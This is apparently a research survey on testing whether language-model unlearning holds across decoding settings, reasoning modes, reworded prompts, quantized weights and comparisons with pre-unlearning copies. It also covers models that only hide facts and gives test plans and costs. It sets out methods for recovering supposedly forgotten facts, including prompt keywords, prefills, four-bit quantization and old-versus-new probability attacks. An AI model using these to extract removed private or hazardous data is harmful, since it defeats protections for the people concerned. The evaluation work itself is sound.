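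Even a small scoring error rate matters when only the highest of many scores counts. Suppose a scorer wrongly passes 1% of incorrect answers, independently each time. Over 128 answers, it would report at least one leak for 72% of questions even if the model never gave a correct answer. An error rate of 0.1% would still produce false leaks on 12% of questions. The reference's 0.622 may therefore include scoring errors as well as lucky guesses. Subtracting the reference helps with both, provided the scorer errs equally often on both models. The error rates may differ if one model writes fluent guesses and the other mostly refuses or produces gibberish.

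### The floor under the R-TOFU curves

The same problem affects the curves that Yoon and colleagues used to compare full, short and empty thinking. Word overlap was 0.40 before their model was trained on information about the authors and 0.74 afterwards, so an overlap of 0.40 after unlearning is compatible with none of that information remaining. Only the 0.34 above it reflects the effect of training. A score of 0.57 is therefore about halfway between the models before and after training, although it could be misread as more than half the true answer.

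The floor also limits the combined answer-forgetting score. If overlap stays at 0.40, the harmonic mean can't exceed

3 / (1/0.60 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.82

even if the other two measures show complete forgetting. Answer IDK scored 0.92 on the smallest forget set, which is possible only if overlap fell to about 0.21 or lower. The method's best result therefore comes from answers with less overlap than those of a model that had never heard of the authors. Refusals would explain this.

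The 0.40 figure is only a rough floor for the curves. It comes from the 10% forget set, while the curves cover the 1% set, and the paper doesn't give a separate floor for each thinking mode. The model that produced it also hadn't trained on the retained authors. A reference model retrained on those authors would have learned the usual form of a TOFU answer, so its answers would probably overlap more even when their facts were wrong. If so, the true floor is higher than 0.40, and even more of the remaining overlap under empty and short thinking could come from ordinary wording.

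### Models that know, never knew, or only hide the answer

In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) checked unlearning tests on models whose contents were known in advance. Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birth city from a list of 12. The models learned the cities of 108 people, then had to forget 48 of them and keep the other 60. No model learned about the remaining 48 people, who served as controls.

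One comparison model learned the facts to be forgotten and kept them. Three others, trained with different random seeds, never saw those facts. Another group learned the facts and then went through NPO with their lower layers frozen. NPO could change only the upper layers, so these models were built to suppress the facts while keeping everything the lower layers had encoded about the cities.

Kaleem used GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Qwen3-0.6B-Base (about 600 million). Kaleem took the first checkpoint with no more than 15% accuracy on the forgotten cities, provided the model had kept most of its other abilities, so that the models compared had forgotten to a similar degree. Chance accuracy is about 8%.

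The results use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten person scores higher in the tested model than in one that never learned the facts. A value of 0.5 means that the measure can't tell the two models apart. By their answers, the suppressed models were almost indistinguishable from the never-trained ones, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 even on reworded questions. Other measures gave a different picture:

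| Measure | Suppressed models | NPO | RMU (Qwen3 only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81–0.91 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.32–0.55 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.82 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the city from the model's internal activations. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an earlier layer's activations to show which city would rank highest at that point. To test relearning, Kaleem retrained each model on half of the unlearned people and measured how much it improved on the other half, compared with retraining on people who had never been in its training data.

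For NPO and RMU, the probe results suggest that the facts are gone, but the relearning results suggest that something remains. The suppressed models show that the probe can detect facts in frozen layers. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the city is no longer available in the simple form the probe can detect. The RMU model relearned the facts even faster than the model that had never unlearned them, although this result comes from a single run.

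Every unlearned model also gave the true city a much lower probability than the never-trained models. On GPT-2, the average log-probability was −9.0 for the never-trained model, or a probability of about 1 in 8,000. For the two NPO runs it was −33 and −36, or less than 1 in 100 trillion. Never having learned someone's birth city would not make its probability this low. Kaleem notes that Yang and Yeung independently found the same pattern in 2026, though with a much smaller gap of about 2.8.

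Part of the drop was general damage, because NPO also lowered the probability of answers about people that no model had learned about. Beyond this general drop, the log-probability of the forgotten answers fell by 8 to 10 on GPT-2 and by 13 to 32 on Qwen3. With RMU on Qwen3, almost all of the drop of 8 was specific to the forgotten people.

Sampling would miss this kind of failure. An answer with a probability of one in 100 trillion won't appear in 128 draws, so leak@k would be lower than for a never-trained model and would look like excellent forgetting. The NPO model in the TOFU experiment instead leaked more than its reference. It may have forgotten less, since it still leaked on 19% of questions under greedy decoding, while Kaleem kept training until accuracy was close to chance. Evaluators therefore need to check for scores that are too low relative to the reference as well as too high.

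Kaleem's evidence comes from very small models and one-token facts. The NPO models on Qwen3 reached the forgetting target only after the study relaxed its limit on general damage, and RMU barely reached it. The suppressed models also represent only one way of hiding knowledge. Results could differ for longer answers, larger models or other methods.

The study also shows how a measurement error can look like forgetting. In an earlier version, the study's code added padding before shorter prompts so that it could process several at once, which made GPT-2 read the words at the wrong positions. The model that knew every fact scored 38% on the forget set before the correction and 100% after it. For one prompt, the error had reduced the probability of the right city from almost 100% to about 2%. A simple way to catch such mistakes is to test the original model with the same code, because a model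 that has just learned the facts should be able to answer.

### What internal probes add and miss

Kaleem's models are much smaller than those in the sampling experiments. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with probes that predict whether a TOFU question belongs to the forget set. They trained one probe on the original model's activations and another on the unlearned model's, and required the two to agree. They then estimated how much information about membership both models still share, which can be at most one bit because the label is yes or no.

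On Llama 8B, the shared information was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU. Replacing the unlearned model with a retrained reference reduced it to 0.002. The methods ranked the same on Gemma and Qwen models. The near-zero result for the reference suggests that the probes aren't simply recognizing the subject or wording of the forget-set questions.

The amount of shared information also predicted how easily an attacker could restore forgotten content by fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 across the three model families, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard test for detecting training data. Probes can therefore reveal a risk that a test based only on answers may miss.

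But these probes don't test whether the model has retained any particular fact. A model might still encode that Moshe Ben-David was one of the authors to be forgotten without being able to output his birthplace. The method also gives only a lower bound on the information that remains, so a low value doesn't prove that none does. RMU has the lowest values here, but in Kaleem's experiment the model quickly relearned the facts after RMU, even though the probe had been at chance.

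The exact numbers may also be unreliable. By the definitions of Goel and colleagues, the information removed and the information still shared should add up to what the original model contained, so the sum should be the same for every unlearning method. For Llama, the sum is 0.63 bits with gradient ascent and 0.89 with RMU. Either the estimates are imprecise or they don't fully follow the definitions. The consistent ranking is more convincing than the individual values.

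Other internal measures can be even less reliable. How far activations move, for example, is weak evidence of what they still encode. Kaleem tested a rule that counts a change as specific to the forgotten facts if activations for those facts moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for the controls. On GPT-2, the rule rejected a procedure that provably removes all linearly readable information about the cities. On Qwen3, it accepted a suppressed model whose lower 27 layers hadn't changed.

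### When nobody can retrain the model

These comparisons require a model that never learned the facts. No such model exists for WMDP, and retraining would be very expensive even if researchers could identify the documents to leave out.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) can't obtain a model that is certain not to know a real subject, so in *The Geometry of Ignorance* they suggest using subjects that no model could know. They asked ten models, most with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about Harry Potter and about TOFU's invented authors. None had trained on TOFU, and all scored 0% on its questions.

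The researchers then compared each model's activations for a question with those for the same question without the identifying names. Removing the names shifted the activations in a similar direction across the Harry Potter questions, but the directions varied much more across the questions about invented authors. The researchers' main measures separated the two subjects in all ten models.

This gives a tester an example of the same model's activations when it doesn't know the answer, without retraining. But the comparison is imperfect, because questions about a famous series of novels differ from questions about individual authors' lives in many ways besides whether the model knows the answers. Peleg and colleagues added Star Wars as another familiar subject, but TOFU remained their only unfamiliar one. Their method also replaces names automatically, which can change how the text is divided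 into tokens and so affect the activations.

For WMDP, a tester could adapt the idea by writing questions about invented organisms or software, choosing an arbitrary answer to each in advance, and sampling as many responses per question as for the real ones. The pass rate would help estimate how often guesses and scoring errors look like knowledge. Another easy control is to score each response to a real question against the answer to a different question. If many of these mismatched pairs pass, the scorer is too lenient.

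Real questions are often easier to guess than invented ones, because general knowledge of biology or computing can rule out some answers. None of these controls measures how often a model trained without the hazardous documents would answer correctly from that knowledge. A rise in WMDP leakage when more answers are sampled can therefore show that the model discloses more, but not how much of it comes from the data the model was meant to forget.

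## Planning a test across decoding settings

Almost any model will produce something that looks like a leak if it gives enough answers under enough settings. A tester therefore has to decide what would count as success before running the test, and that decision depends on what the model was meant to forget.

### State the claim and the tolerable leak

For a private fact such as a phone number, a single correct answer can cause harm. The claim should therefore give a number of attempts and an acceptable chance that any of them leaks the fact. If a company accepts a 5% chance of a leak over 128 attempts, the leak rate per answer has to stay below about 0.04%.

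For copyrighted text, the claim should specify the passage length that matters and how many words may differ from the original. Because the tester knows the target wording, a tester with access to the weights can add up the probabilities of near-copies, as Cooper and colleagues did, which usually takes less compute than sampling.

For dangerous knowledge, one correct multiple-choice answer means little. It is better to report how much useful content the model's free-form answers contain, compared with the original model's answers and with answers to control questions that nobody could answer.

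The tester also has to choose whether to test for removal or non-disclosure. For removal, the unlearned model's leak rate should match the retrained reference's, and a rate far below that is also a warning sign. For non-disclosure, the leak rate has to stay at or below a fixed ceiling.

### List the settings a user can reach

In late 2026, some hosted reasoning models give users much less control over decoding than researchers had in the experiments on open models. OpenAI's reference page for its most capable model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the model has no "none" level, and developers must remove temperature and top-p from any request that uses reasoning, so users can't adjust either sampling setting.

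GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model in the same family, does have a "none" reasoning level. Users can set the temperature and top-p only when reasoning is off. When it is on, they have to use OpenAI's sampling settings, so a test can't cover every combination of reasoning level and temperature.

According to Anthropic's model list, thinking is always on for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic lets developers disable it for the older Claude Opus 5, subject to a limit on effort, but warns that the model may then occasionally put internal tags in its visible output. These tags could confuse a parser that separates reasoning traces from answers.

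Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that a Claude model with thinking turned on decides for each request whether to think and how much, and that at low effort it skips thinking on simple tasks. Questions about a single forgotten fact may well count as simple. Answers at one effort level can therefore include some with thinking and some without, so a tester should record which is which.

Some services reject a setting they don't support, and others ignore it. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide for Amazon's cloud service, says that a request to disable thinking in Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, says that Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores temperature and top-p. Someone who tested three temperatures there would be testing one setting three times, and might conclude that temperature makes no difference. A quick check is to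 ask the same open-ended question 20 times at the lowest temperature and 20 times at the highest. If the answers vary equally at both, the service may be ignoring the parameter.

Even if a service fixes its sampling settings, users can ask the same question repeatedly. Unless the service decodes greedily, each repeat is another random draw, and only usage limits restrict the number of draws. The tester should also find out whether the service accepts a prefill.

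If a developer releases the weights, none of these restrictions apply. Users run the model with their own code, so they can set any temperature, remove the top-p limit, and start the output with an empty pair of thinking tags or the first words of an answer. They can also draw as many answers as their hardware allows. A tester should treat every setting as reachable, including those the developer advises against.

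### Choose a grid and run three models on it

A practical grid for an open reasoning model combines full, short and empty thinking with three ways of choosing tokens:

- greedy decoding, for comparison with earlier results;
- the product's default sampling, or a common setting such as temperature 0.8 with top-p 0.95, which Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*;
- temperature 1 with no top-p limit.

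The last setting is there because top-p affected leakage more than temperature did in the experiments by Reisizadeh and colleagues. If the budget allows only one sampled setting, removing the top-p limit is probably more informative than raising the temperature.

Testing the two kinds of control in combination matters because the main experiments varied them separately. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled from models with no thinking mode, while Li, Fan and Zhuang changed the trace but always decoded greedily. Qian and colleagues sampled from two Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a trace, but their list of recovery settings does not include a thinking mode.

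The effects of sampling and thinking mode may not be additive. Under full thinking, random sampling produces a different reasoning trace each time, so 200 answers come from 200 different traces, whereas under empty thinking only the answer varies. Sampling could therefore recover more unlearned information under full thinking than a comparison of the modes under greedy decoding would suggest.

The tester then runs the original model, the unlearned model and the retrained reference on the same questions with the same code. The original model's scores show whether the questions and the scorer work in each cell of the grid. If the original model can't give the facts under empty thinking, the unlearned model's failure to give them there is not evidence of forgetting. The reference model's scores show how many correct answers to expect from guessing, and the tester needs to run it separately in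 each cell.

### Read the answers and report the worst setting

Only the highest-scoring answer to each question counts towards leak@k at the largest *k*, so those are the answers to read by hand. With 400 questions and nine cells, there are 3,600 such answers per model, which take ten hours to read at ten seconds each. Reading only the default and worst cells takes a little over two hours.

The reader should also check some answers that the scorer rejected. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025), 37.5% of the correct answers had a ROUGE-L score below 0.2. One of them was "100GB", which scored zero against "100gigabytes". Judges can be too lenient. Qian and colleagues told their judge to accept any response that contained the true answer, so a response that listed several countries would pass if one of them was right.

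The report should give the results for the default and worst settings, and the number of settings tried. Picking the worst of several noisy results overstates the worst-case leakage, though not by much in a full grid. If nine cells had the same true leak@128 and each estimate had a standard deviation of 0.007, as in the repeated TOFU runs, the highest estimate would be about 0.01 too high on average. The bias grows with fewer samples, and re-estimating the chosen cell's result from fresh answers removes it.

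"Worst" can also mean the most revealing answer to each question across all the settings. This is closer to what a determined user could get, because the setting that leaks information may differ from one question to the next. The tester then has to score the reference the same way.

### What the grid costs

The table gives the size of the grid for one model, with 400 questions and 200 answers per question in each sampled cell. It assumes 700 tokens for an answer with a full trace and 100 for any other answer.

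| Part of the grid | Answers | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, all three thinking modes | 1,200 | 0.4 million |
| Two sampled settings, full thinking | 160,000 | 112 million |
| Two sampled settings, short and empty thinking | 320,000 | 32 million |
| Total | 481,200 | 144 million |

Testing three models takes about 1.44 million answers, or 433 million tokens. Generating them would cost about $4,300 at Anthropic's list price for Claude Sonnet 5.5 ($10 per million output tokens) and about $17,300 at its list price for Claude Fable 5.2 ($40). These figures are only a rough guide, because a tester with three versions of a model would normally run them on rented or owned hardware.

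Reisizadeh and colleagues took about 40 minutes to generate and score 80,000 TOFU answers from a one-billion-parameter model. The grid has 18 sampled cells of that size across the three models, which would take about 12 hours with a model that small on the same hardware. An eight-billion-parameter reasoning model would take considerably longer because it is larger and also writes traces, which theirs did not.

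Full thinking accounts for a third of the answers but more than three quarters of the tokens. A cheaper plan therefore spends little on it until there is a reason to spend more:

1. Run greedy decoding in all three thinking modes on all three models. This takes 3,600 answers and should expose most faults in the prompts, parser and scorer.
2. Draw ten answers per question at temperature 1 with no top-p limit, in each thinking mode, from the unlearned model and the reference. This takes 24,000 answers. Compare the share of questions that leaked at least once as well as the average leak rate.
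3. Choose 100 questions at random and draw 200 fresh answers to each, from the same two models, in the default setting and in the worst setting found so far. This takes 80,000 answers.

The staged plan needs 107,600 answers, about 7% of the full grid. Under the same assumptions, it would cost about $400 if the worst setting has a short or empty trace and $640 if it has a full one.

The saving makes rare leaks easier to miss. A question that leaks in 2% of answers has an 82% chance of showing no leak in ten draws. With only 100 of the 400 questions, a leak@128 near 0.7 also has a margin of error of up to 8 percentage points at 95% confidence. That is precise enough to find a badly leaking model, but an excess as small as NPO's 0.12 over the reference on TOFU could be hard to confirm. For private facts, it would be better to keep all the questions and test fewer settings than to use a random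 subset, because the unlearning claim covers every fact.

### The case for one default setting

Some laboratories will prefer to test a single setting. Greedy decoding with full thinking needs only 400 answers per model, and the results are easy to repeat and compare across papers. Testing a single setting also prevents anyone from trying many and reporting only the one that supports their argument. A company whose hosted service has fixed settings can also argue that results from other settings don't show how the model behaves for its users.

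For reasoning models, the strongest of these arguments is the compute required, because their traces are long. Repeatability is a weaker argument, since averages over 400 questions hardly changed between repeated sampling runs. A tester can also prevent selective reporting by publishing the grid of decoding settings before running the test.

The main problem is that greedy decoding may not be anyone's default. Defaults also differ between models, even within one company. For example, Anthropic's default effort is medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and high for Claude Fable 5.2. A greedy result with full thinking is useful as a common figure for comparing methods, but it isn't enough to support a claim that a model has forgotten something. A company with a hosted model can reasonably leave out combinations of settings its users can't reach, if it limits the claim to that service and repeats the test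 when the settings change.

### What no leaks in 200 answers proves

Suppose a model gives 200 independent answers to one question and none leaks. If its true leak rate is *q*, the chance of this result is (1 − *q*)²⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *q* is 1.49%, so the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is about 1.5%.

A rate of 1.5% sounds low, but over 128 attempts it gives a chance of at least one leak of

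1 − (1 − 0.0149)¹²⁸ ≈ 0.85

The true risk may be zero. The test simply hasn't ruled out a risk as high as 85%. For *n* clean answers and *k* later attempts, the upper bound on the risk is

1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*)

With 1,000 clean answers, the bound for 128 attempts is still 32%. Bringing it below 5% requires *n* to be about 58 times *k*, or roughly 7,500 clean answers. For 400 questions, that comes to three million answers from one model in one setting, more than twice as many as the full grid takes for all three models.

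Pooling answers across questions gives a tight bound on the average leak rate, but a much looser one for any single question. If 400 questions produce 80,000 answers and no leaks, the 95% upper bound on the average leak rate is 0.0037%. The average would also be 0.0037% if one question leaked at 1.5% and the other 399 never leaked, and that one question would have an 85% chance of leaking at least once in 128 attempts. A bound on the average may be enough for a large body of news articles, but it doesn't rule out a high leak rate for one person's phone number.

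If some questions do leak, claims about the rest become weaker, because with 400 questions there are many chances for a leaky one to look clean by luck. A standard correction raises the bound on each clean question from 1.5% to about 4.4%, so that all the bounds hold at once with 95% confidence.

These figures assume independent draws, so 200 greedy runs count as one answer, and so do 200 sampled runs that reuse the same random seed. They also assume the scorer catches every leak. If it catches only half, the bound of 1.5% becomes 3%. For an exact string, calculating its probability from the model's weights avoids the need to sample.

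### Leaks that appear when the question changes

The zero-leak bound applies to one wording of the question. Zhang and colleagues used a method they call FocusOnKey to test how much a small addition to the prompt could recover. For each question that the original model answered correctly, they removed one token at a time and measured how much less probable the answer became. They treated the tokens with the largest effect as keywords. They then gave the unlearned model the same question with an instruction to focus on some of those keywords, and decoded greedily.

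In one case, the unlearned model had ignored the word "Northern" in the question. Adding "Your answer should focus on How, Northern" to the prompt brought back the correct answer. The instruction repeats words from the question, so it doesn't supply the answer. However, choosing those words requires access to the original model.

The researchers compared FocusOnKey with random sampling on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. These are the average shares of apparently forgotten answers that each method recovered across six unlearning methods:

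| Forgotten material | Random sampling | FocusOnKey, greedy |
|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 33.8% | 51.2% |
| Harry Potter books | 15.3% | 30.7% |
| WMDP biology | 31.3% | 54.4% |

FocusOnKey recovered 1.5 to 2 times as much as random sampling, but the researchers tried several keyword combinations for each question and don't state how many random answers they drew for comparison. More attempts produce more lucky guesses, and without a baseline model that never learned the material, it is unclear how much of the recovery was memory.

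Qian and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Zhang's, later compared the two methods, giving FocusOnKey one attempt per question and sampling five. On direct questions, sampling recovered more in 13 of 18 combinations of model and unlearning method. Which method recovers more seems to depend heavily on the number of attempts, so a fair comparison would give both the same number. In any case, a test plan should include some reworded prompts, each with its own sample of answers.

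### The leak-resistance benchmark

Qian and colleagues made that comparison in a benchmark that uses both direct and indirect questions. It covers facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books, six unlearning methods, and three models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The indirect questions require the model to use a forgotten fact without mentioning it. If the fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, the question asks on which continent he held citizenship. Besides such chains, the benchmark has questions that:

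- apply a general rule to a particular case;
- refer to someone by another name;
- ask what two things have in common;
- rule out the alternatives until one is left;
- reason backwards from a consequence that is false.

GPT-4o wrote the questions, and other language models checked that each one had a single answer and really depended on the facts behind it.

Forgetting varied widely with the type of question. The task vectors method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. On the 8B model, it reduced accuracy on chain questions by 63.5% but on backward-reasoning questions by only 27.6%. Another method, which shifts the model's attention away from important words in the forget set, raised the same model's accuracy on rule questions by 54.8%. A benchmark with only direct questions would not show these differences.

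The benchmark then tries to recover answers by drawing five samples, by using FocusOnKey, and by reducing the numerical precision of the weights to four bits, known as quantization. These are some of its results for direct questions:

| Unlearning method and model | Five samples | FocusOnKey | Four-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, Llama 8B | 49.2% | 30.9% | 82.3% |
| NPO, Qwen3 14B | 29.8% | 25.3% | 82.1% |
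| NPO, Qwen3 32B | 39.0% | 34.1% | 86.9% |
| Attention shifting, Qwen3 32B | 90.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The NPO results extend the evidence on sampling to a 32-billion-parameter model, while most of the decoding experiments used models with one to eight billion parameters. The results don't show a trend with size, partly because the researchers tuned each method separately for each model. The benchmark also has no retrained reference model, so some of the recovered answers may be guesses.

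The last row shows why one kind of test can't replace another. A tester who used only FocusOnKey and four-bit weights would have found no leaks in a model that produced 91% of the apparently forgotten answers in five samples.

### Leaks that appear when the weights change

Quantization saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a few values, 16 with four bits. Qian and colleagues explain that unlearning methods make only small changes to the weights to preserve the model's other abilities, and that rounding can erase those changes. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, an original weight of 0.51 and an unlearned weight of 0.54 both become 0.5. The quantized unlearned model is then close to the quantized original.

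Across the three models, quantizing the weights to four bits restored 78% to 89% of the answers that gradient ascent and NPO had apparently removed. No decoding setting on the full-precision model would reveal this directly. Since many people quantize open models to run them on cheaper hardware, a test of released weights should include at least one quantized copy. A company that serves a quantized model should run the whole test on that version.

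Decoding tests also miss information that further training can restore, as it did in Kaleem's relearning experiments. A tester can check for this by giving the unlearned model and the reference model the same short training run.

### Leaks that need an earlier copy of the model

An attacker who kept a copy of the model from before unlearning can compare it with the unlearned model. In *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), this attack worked even after exact unlearning, where the researchers went back to the pretrained model and fine-tuned it without the forget set.

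Their method favours tokens that became less probable after the data was removed. If *p* is a token's probability in the old model and *p′* its probability in the new one, the token's score is

*p*^*w* · *p′*^(1 − *w*)

where *w* controls how much the difference counts. With *w* = 2, the score is *p*²/*p′*. Suppose the old model gives a common word a probability of 0.40 and the forgotten word 0.30, and the new model gives them 0.40 and 0.10. Greedy decoding from the old model picks the common word. The combined scores are 0.40 for the common word and 0.90 for the forgotten one, so the attacker picks the forgotten word. A filter excludes tokens that the old model considers extremely improbable, because small differences between such tokens can otherwise produce nonsense.

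The researchers gave the models the first half of each text and counted how often the output matched the rest exactly. On MUSE, the results were:

| Model | New copy alone | Old copy alone | Both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |

On invented medical records, using the models from before and after the update raised exact matches from 14% to 21%. The attacker must know the opening of the text and have token probabilities from both models. These probabilities are easy to get if the weights are released. For a hosted model, the service would have to reveal them, and the attacker would need to have saved the old ones before the update.

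A retrained reference can't serve as the standard here, because the new copy in this experiment is itself a retrained model. Tested alone, it reveals almost nothing, as unlearning is meant to ensure. The extra leak comes from comparing it with the old copy. Wu and colleagues tried to make this comparison less revealing by adding unrelated data during retraining, but even ten times as much data as the forget set reduced the leakage only slightly. Adding enough noise to the training updates largely removed the advantage of having both copies, but also ruined much of what the model was meant to retain.

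Most of the exposure in the Llama experiment came from the old copy alone. If the original weights have been public, anyone making a claim about the unlearned model should therefore state that the claim doesn't cover people who kept a copy of those weights.

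## Training a model so that forgetting holds across settings

When a model leaks under random sampling or with shortened reasoning, its developer can train it further or control its output without changing the weights. Reisizadeh and colleagues compared three training methods designed to reduce leaks under repeated sampling, testing them on TOFU at temperature 1 with no top-p limit. The retain score is the share of sampled answers to retained questions that pass the automatic check for implied answers.

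| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| Partial model collapse | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

### Making the answers less varied

NPO+ENT, which Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn proposed, adds an entropy penalty to NPO. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its next-token probabilities:

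H = −Σ *p* log *p*

Training lowers the average entropy over the tokens of each forget-set answer, so that sampling behaves more like greedy decoding. Two equally probable tokens have an entropy of 0.69, while a 99% to 1% split has an entropy of 0.06.

The penalty rewards a sharper distribution regardless of which answer is most probable. If the forgotten name is still the most probable answer, sharpening the distribution makes it more probable. This may be why NPO+ENT leaked more than plain NPO, both under greedy decoding (25.2% against 19.0%) and at every value of *k*. The model was also far from deterministic, since its leak@128 was higher than its leak@1, and the two would have been equal if it had given the same answer every time.

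The comparison may be unfair to NPO+ENT, which used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, while NPO used 10⁻⁵. Stronger training might have reduced the variety further. A user who controls the temperature could still undo some of that reduction. If training lowers a sensitive token's probability to 0.1% and there is only one alternative token, a temperature of 2 raises it to about 3%.

### Retraining on the model's own answers

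Generative models that train repeatedly on their own output gradually lose variety, which researchers call model collapse. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, cause this deliberately, but only for forget-set questions. Their method, partial model collapse (PMC), repeats four steps:

1. Draw several random answers to a forget-set question.
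2. Give each answer a reward *r*, equal to 1 minus its word overlap with the original model's greedy answer.
3. Choose one answer at random, favouring high rewards.
4. Train on the chosen answer in the usual way, together with retain-set examples.

In the third step, the probability of choosing answer *i* is

exp(*r*ᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(*r*ⱼ/τ)

where a smaller τ favours the highest reward more strongly.

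An idealised example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose the model gives its original answer 90% of the time and a completely different one 10% of the time. The developer draws two answers and trains on the different one whenever it appears. They train on the original answer only if both draws produce it, which happens 0.9² = 81% of the time. If the trained model then gives the original answer at exactly that rate, five more rounds lower the rate to 66%, 43%, 19%, 3% and 0.1%.

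The paper's proof of convergence also assumes perfect training. It requires the model to give some probability to the highest-reward answers from the start, because a model that always gave the forgotten answer would produce no other answers to reward.

PMC doesn't need the true answers, which is useful when a developer no longer has the data or can't share it. But it does need the original model's answer to move away from, and for a well-memorised fact that answer will usually be the true one.

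Scholten and colleagues tested PMC on TOFU with models of up to 12 billion parameters, trying 100 configurations of each unlearning method. They drew 100 answers per question and scored the most revealing one by word overlap. PMC leaked much less than the existing methods that train against the true answers. A model trained to say "I don't know" also did well under sampling, but leaked heavily when they started its output with "The answer is:". PMC leaked less in both tests.

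Another test measured whether unlearning affected the use of the same words outside the forgotten facts. If a model forgets that John Doe is a carpenter, it should still be able to write "carpenter" elsewhere. On Wikipedia text, NPO reduced the probability of words from the forget set by 0.12 on average, compared with a model trained only on the retained data. With PMC, the differences centred on zero.

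The two studies differ on how much PMC harms a model's other abilities. Scholten and colleagues found little effect on general-knowledge benchmarks, but Reisizadeh and colleagues saw the retain score fall by more than a third in their comparison. They used a one-billion-parameter model and a different measure, and did not list their PMC settings. When training stops may also matter, because Scholten and colleagues saw performance drop sharply as the answers collapsed and then recover, so a run that stopped too early would look worse.

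After PMC, the models made up facts, wrote gibberish, or gave refusals such as "There is no public information". The reward treats these alike as long as they share few words with the original answer. A developer who wanted readable refusals would have to reward them explicitly.

### Training against the leaks that sampling finds

An ordinary forget set contains a fixed wording of each answer, so a model may learn to avoid that wording and still state the fact in other words. RULE, a method from Reisizadeh and colleagues, adds the model's own wordings to the forget set.

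On TOFU, RULE starts with ordinary unlearning and then runs three more rounds. In each round, the current model generates 20 random answers to every forget-set question and 5 to every retain-set question. The entailment classifier picks out the answers that contain the true answer. RULE adds leaking answers to the forget set and correct answers about retained authors to the retain set, then trains for five epochs. The process takes about two hours, half of it spent generating answers.

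The version of RULE in the table uses the gradient-difference loss. RULE also lowered leak@128 when combined with NPO, SimNPO or RMU, so the gain doesn't depend on one loss function.

RULE's retain score is higher than the original model's. RULE trained the model on classifier-approved answers about retained authors, and the same classifier produces the retain score, so the higher score doesn't mean that the model became more capable in general.

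The results on MUSE-News are much weaker. The researchers started with the BLUR-NPO model and had GPT-4o write training questions from the news articles, checking that none of the questions appeared in the test. RULE reduced leak@128 from 0.79 to 0.68, but it also reduced the retain score from 0.24 to 0.20, the lowest of any method in that comparison. The original model's retain score was 0.32.

With one answer per question, RULE leaked slightly more than BLUR-NPO, at 0.15 against 0.12. But the 0.12 is inconsistent with BLUR-NPO's leak@2 of 0.28. The higher of two scores can't exceed their sum, so leak@2 can be at most twice leak@1, or 0.24. The comparison at small *k* is therefore unreliable. Some of RULE's improvement at large *k* may also come from a general loss of ability.

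### Training on the reasoning trace

R²MU, which Wang and colleagues developed for reasoning models, extends RMU to the reasoning trace. It pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set reasoning towards random vectors, while training on ordinary reasoning examples so that the model can still solve problems.

R²MU nearly eliminated leaking traces in tests on hazardous knowledge, but Maccoby and Wang found that it greatly reduced the models' utility on *R-TOFU*. They measured utility by combining the quality and variety of a model's answers about retained authors, real authors and general facts. Utility fell from 0.79 to between 0.55 and 0.59 for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 0.65 to 0.38 for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Of the Qwen model's responses that didn't leak, 91% were incoherent.

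According to Maccoby and Wang, the reasoning examples come from mathematics. These examples may do little to preserve reasoning about authors, although the two studies also differ in their data and questions.

Maccoby and Wang tested R²MU only with greedy decoding and full thinking. When the model gets stuck in its trace and never reaches an answer, this test can't show whether it could still answer directly. Testing with empty thinking, which skips the trace, is therefore especially important for R²MU.

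### Checking the text during generation

STaR and REDaCT leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model generates text. STaR, by Zhou and colleagues, keeps the forget set available and uses a classifier to estimate whether each question concerns it. If so, STaR retrieves the closest item from the set, extracts its names and other sensitive phrases, and adds a safety instruction to the question.

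STaR changes the model's token scores during generation. A token that would complete a forbidden phrase gets a score of minus infinity, so the model can't select it under any sampling setting. Tokens with a similar meaning get a smaller penalty. STaR also checks the finished text. If the text still looks sensitive, STaR forbids more tokens and generates again. If the text isn't fluent, STaR replaces it with a standard refusal.

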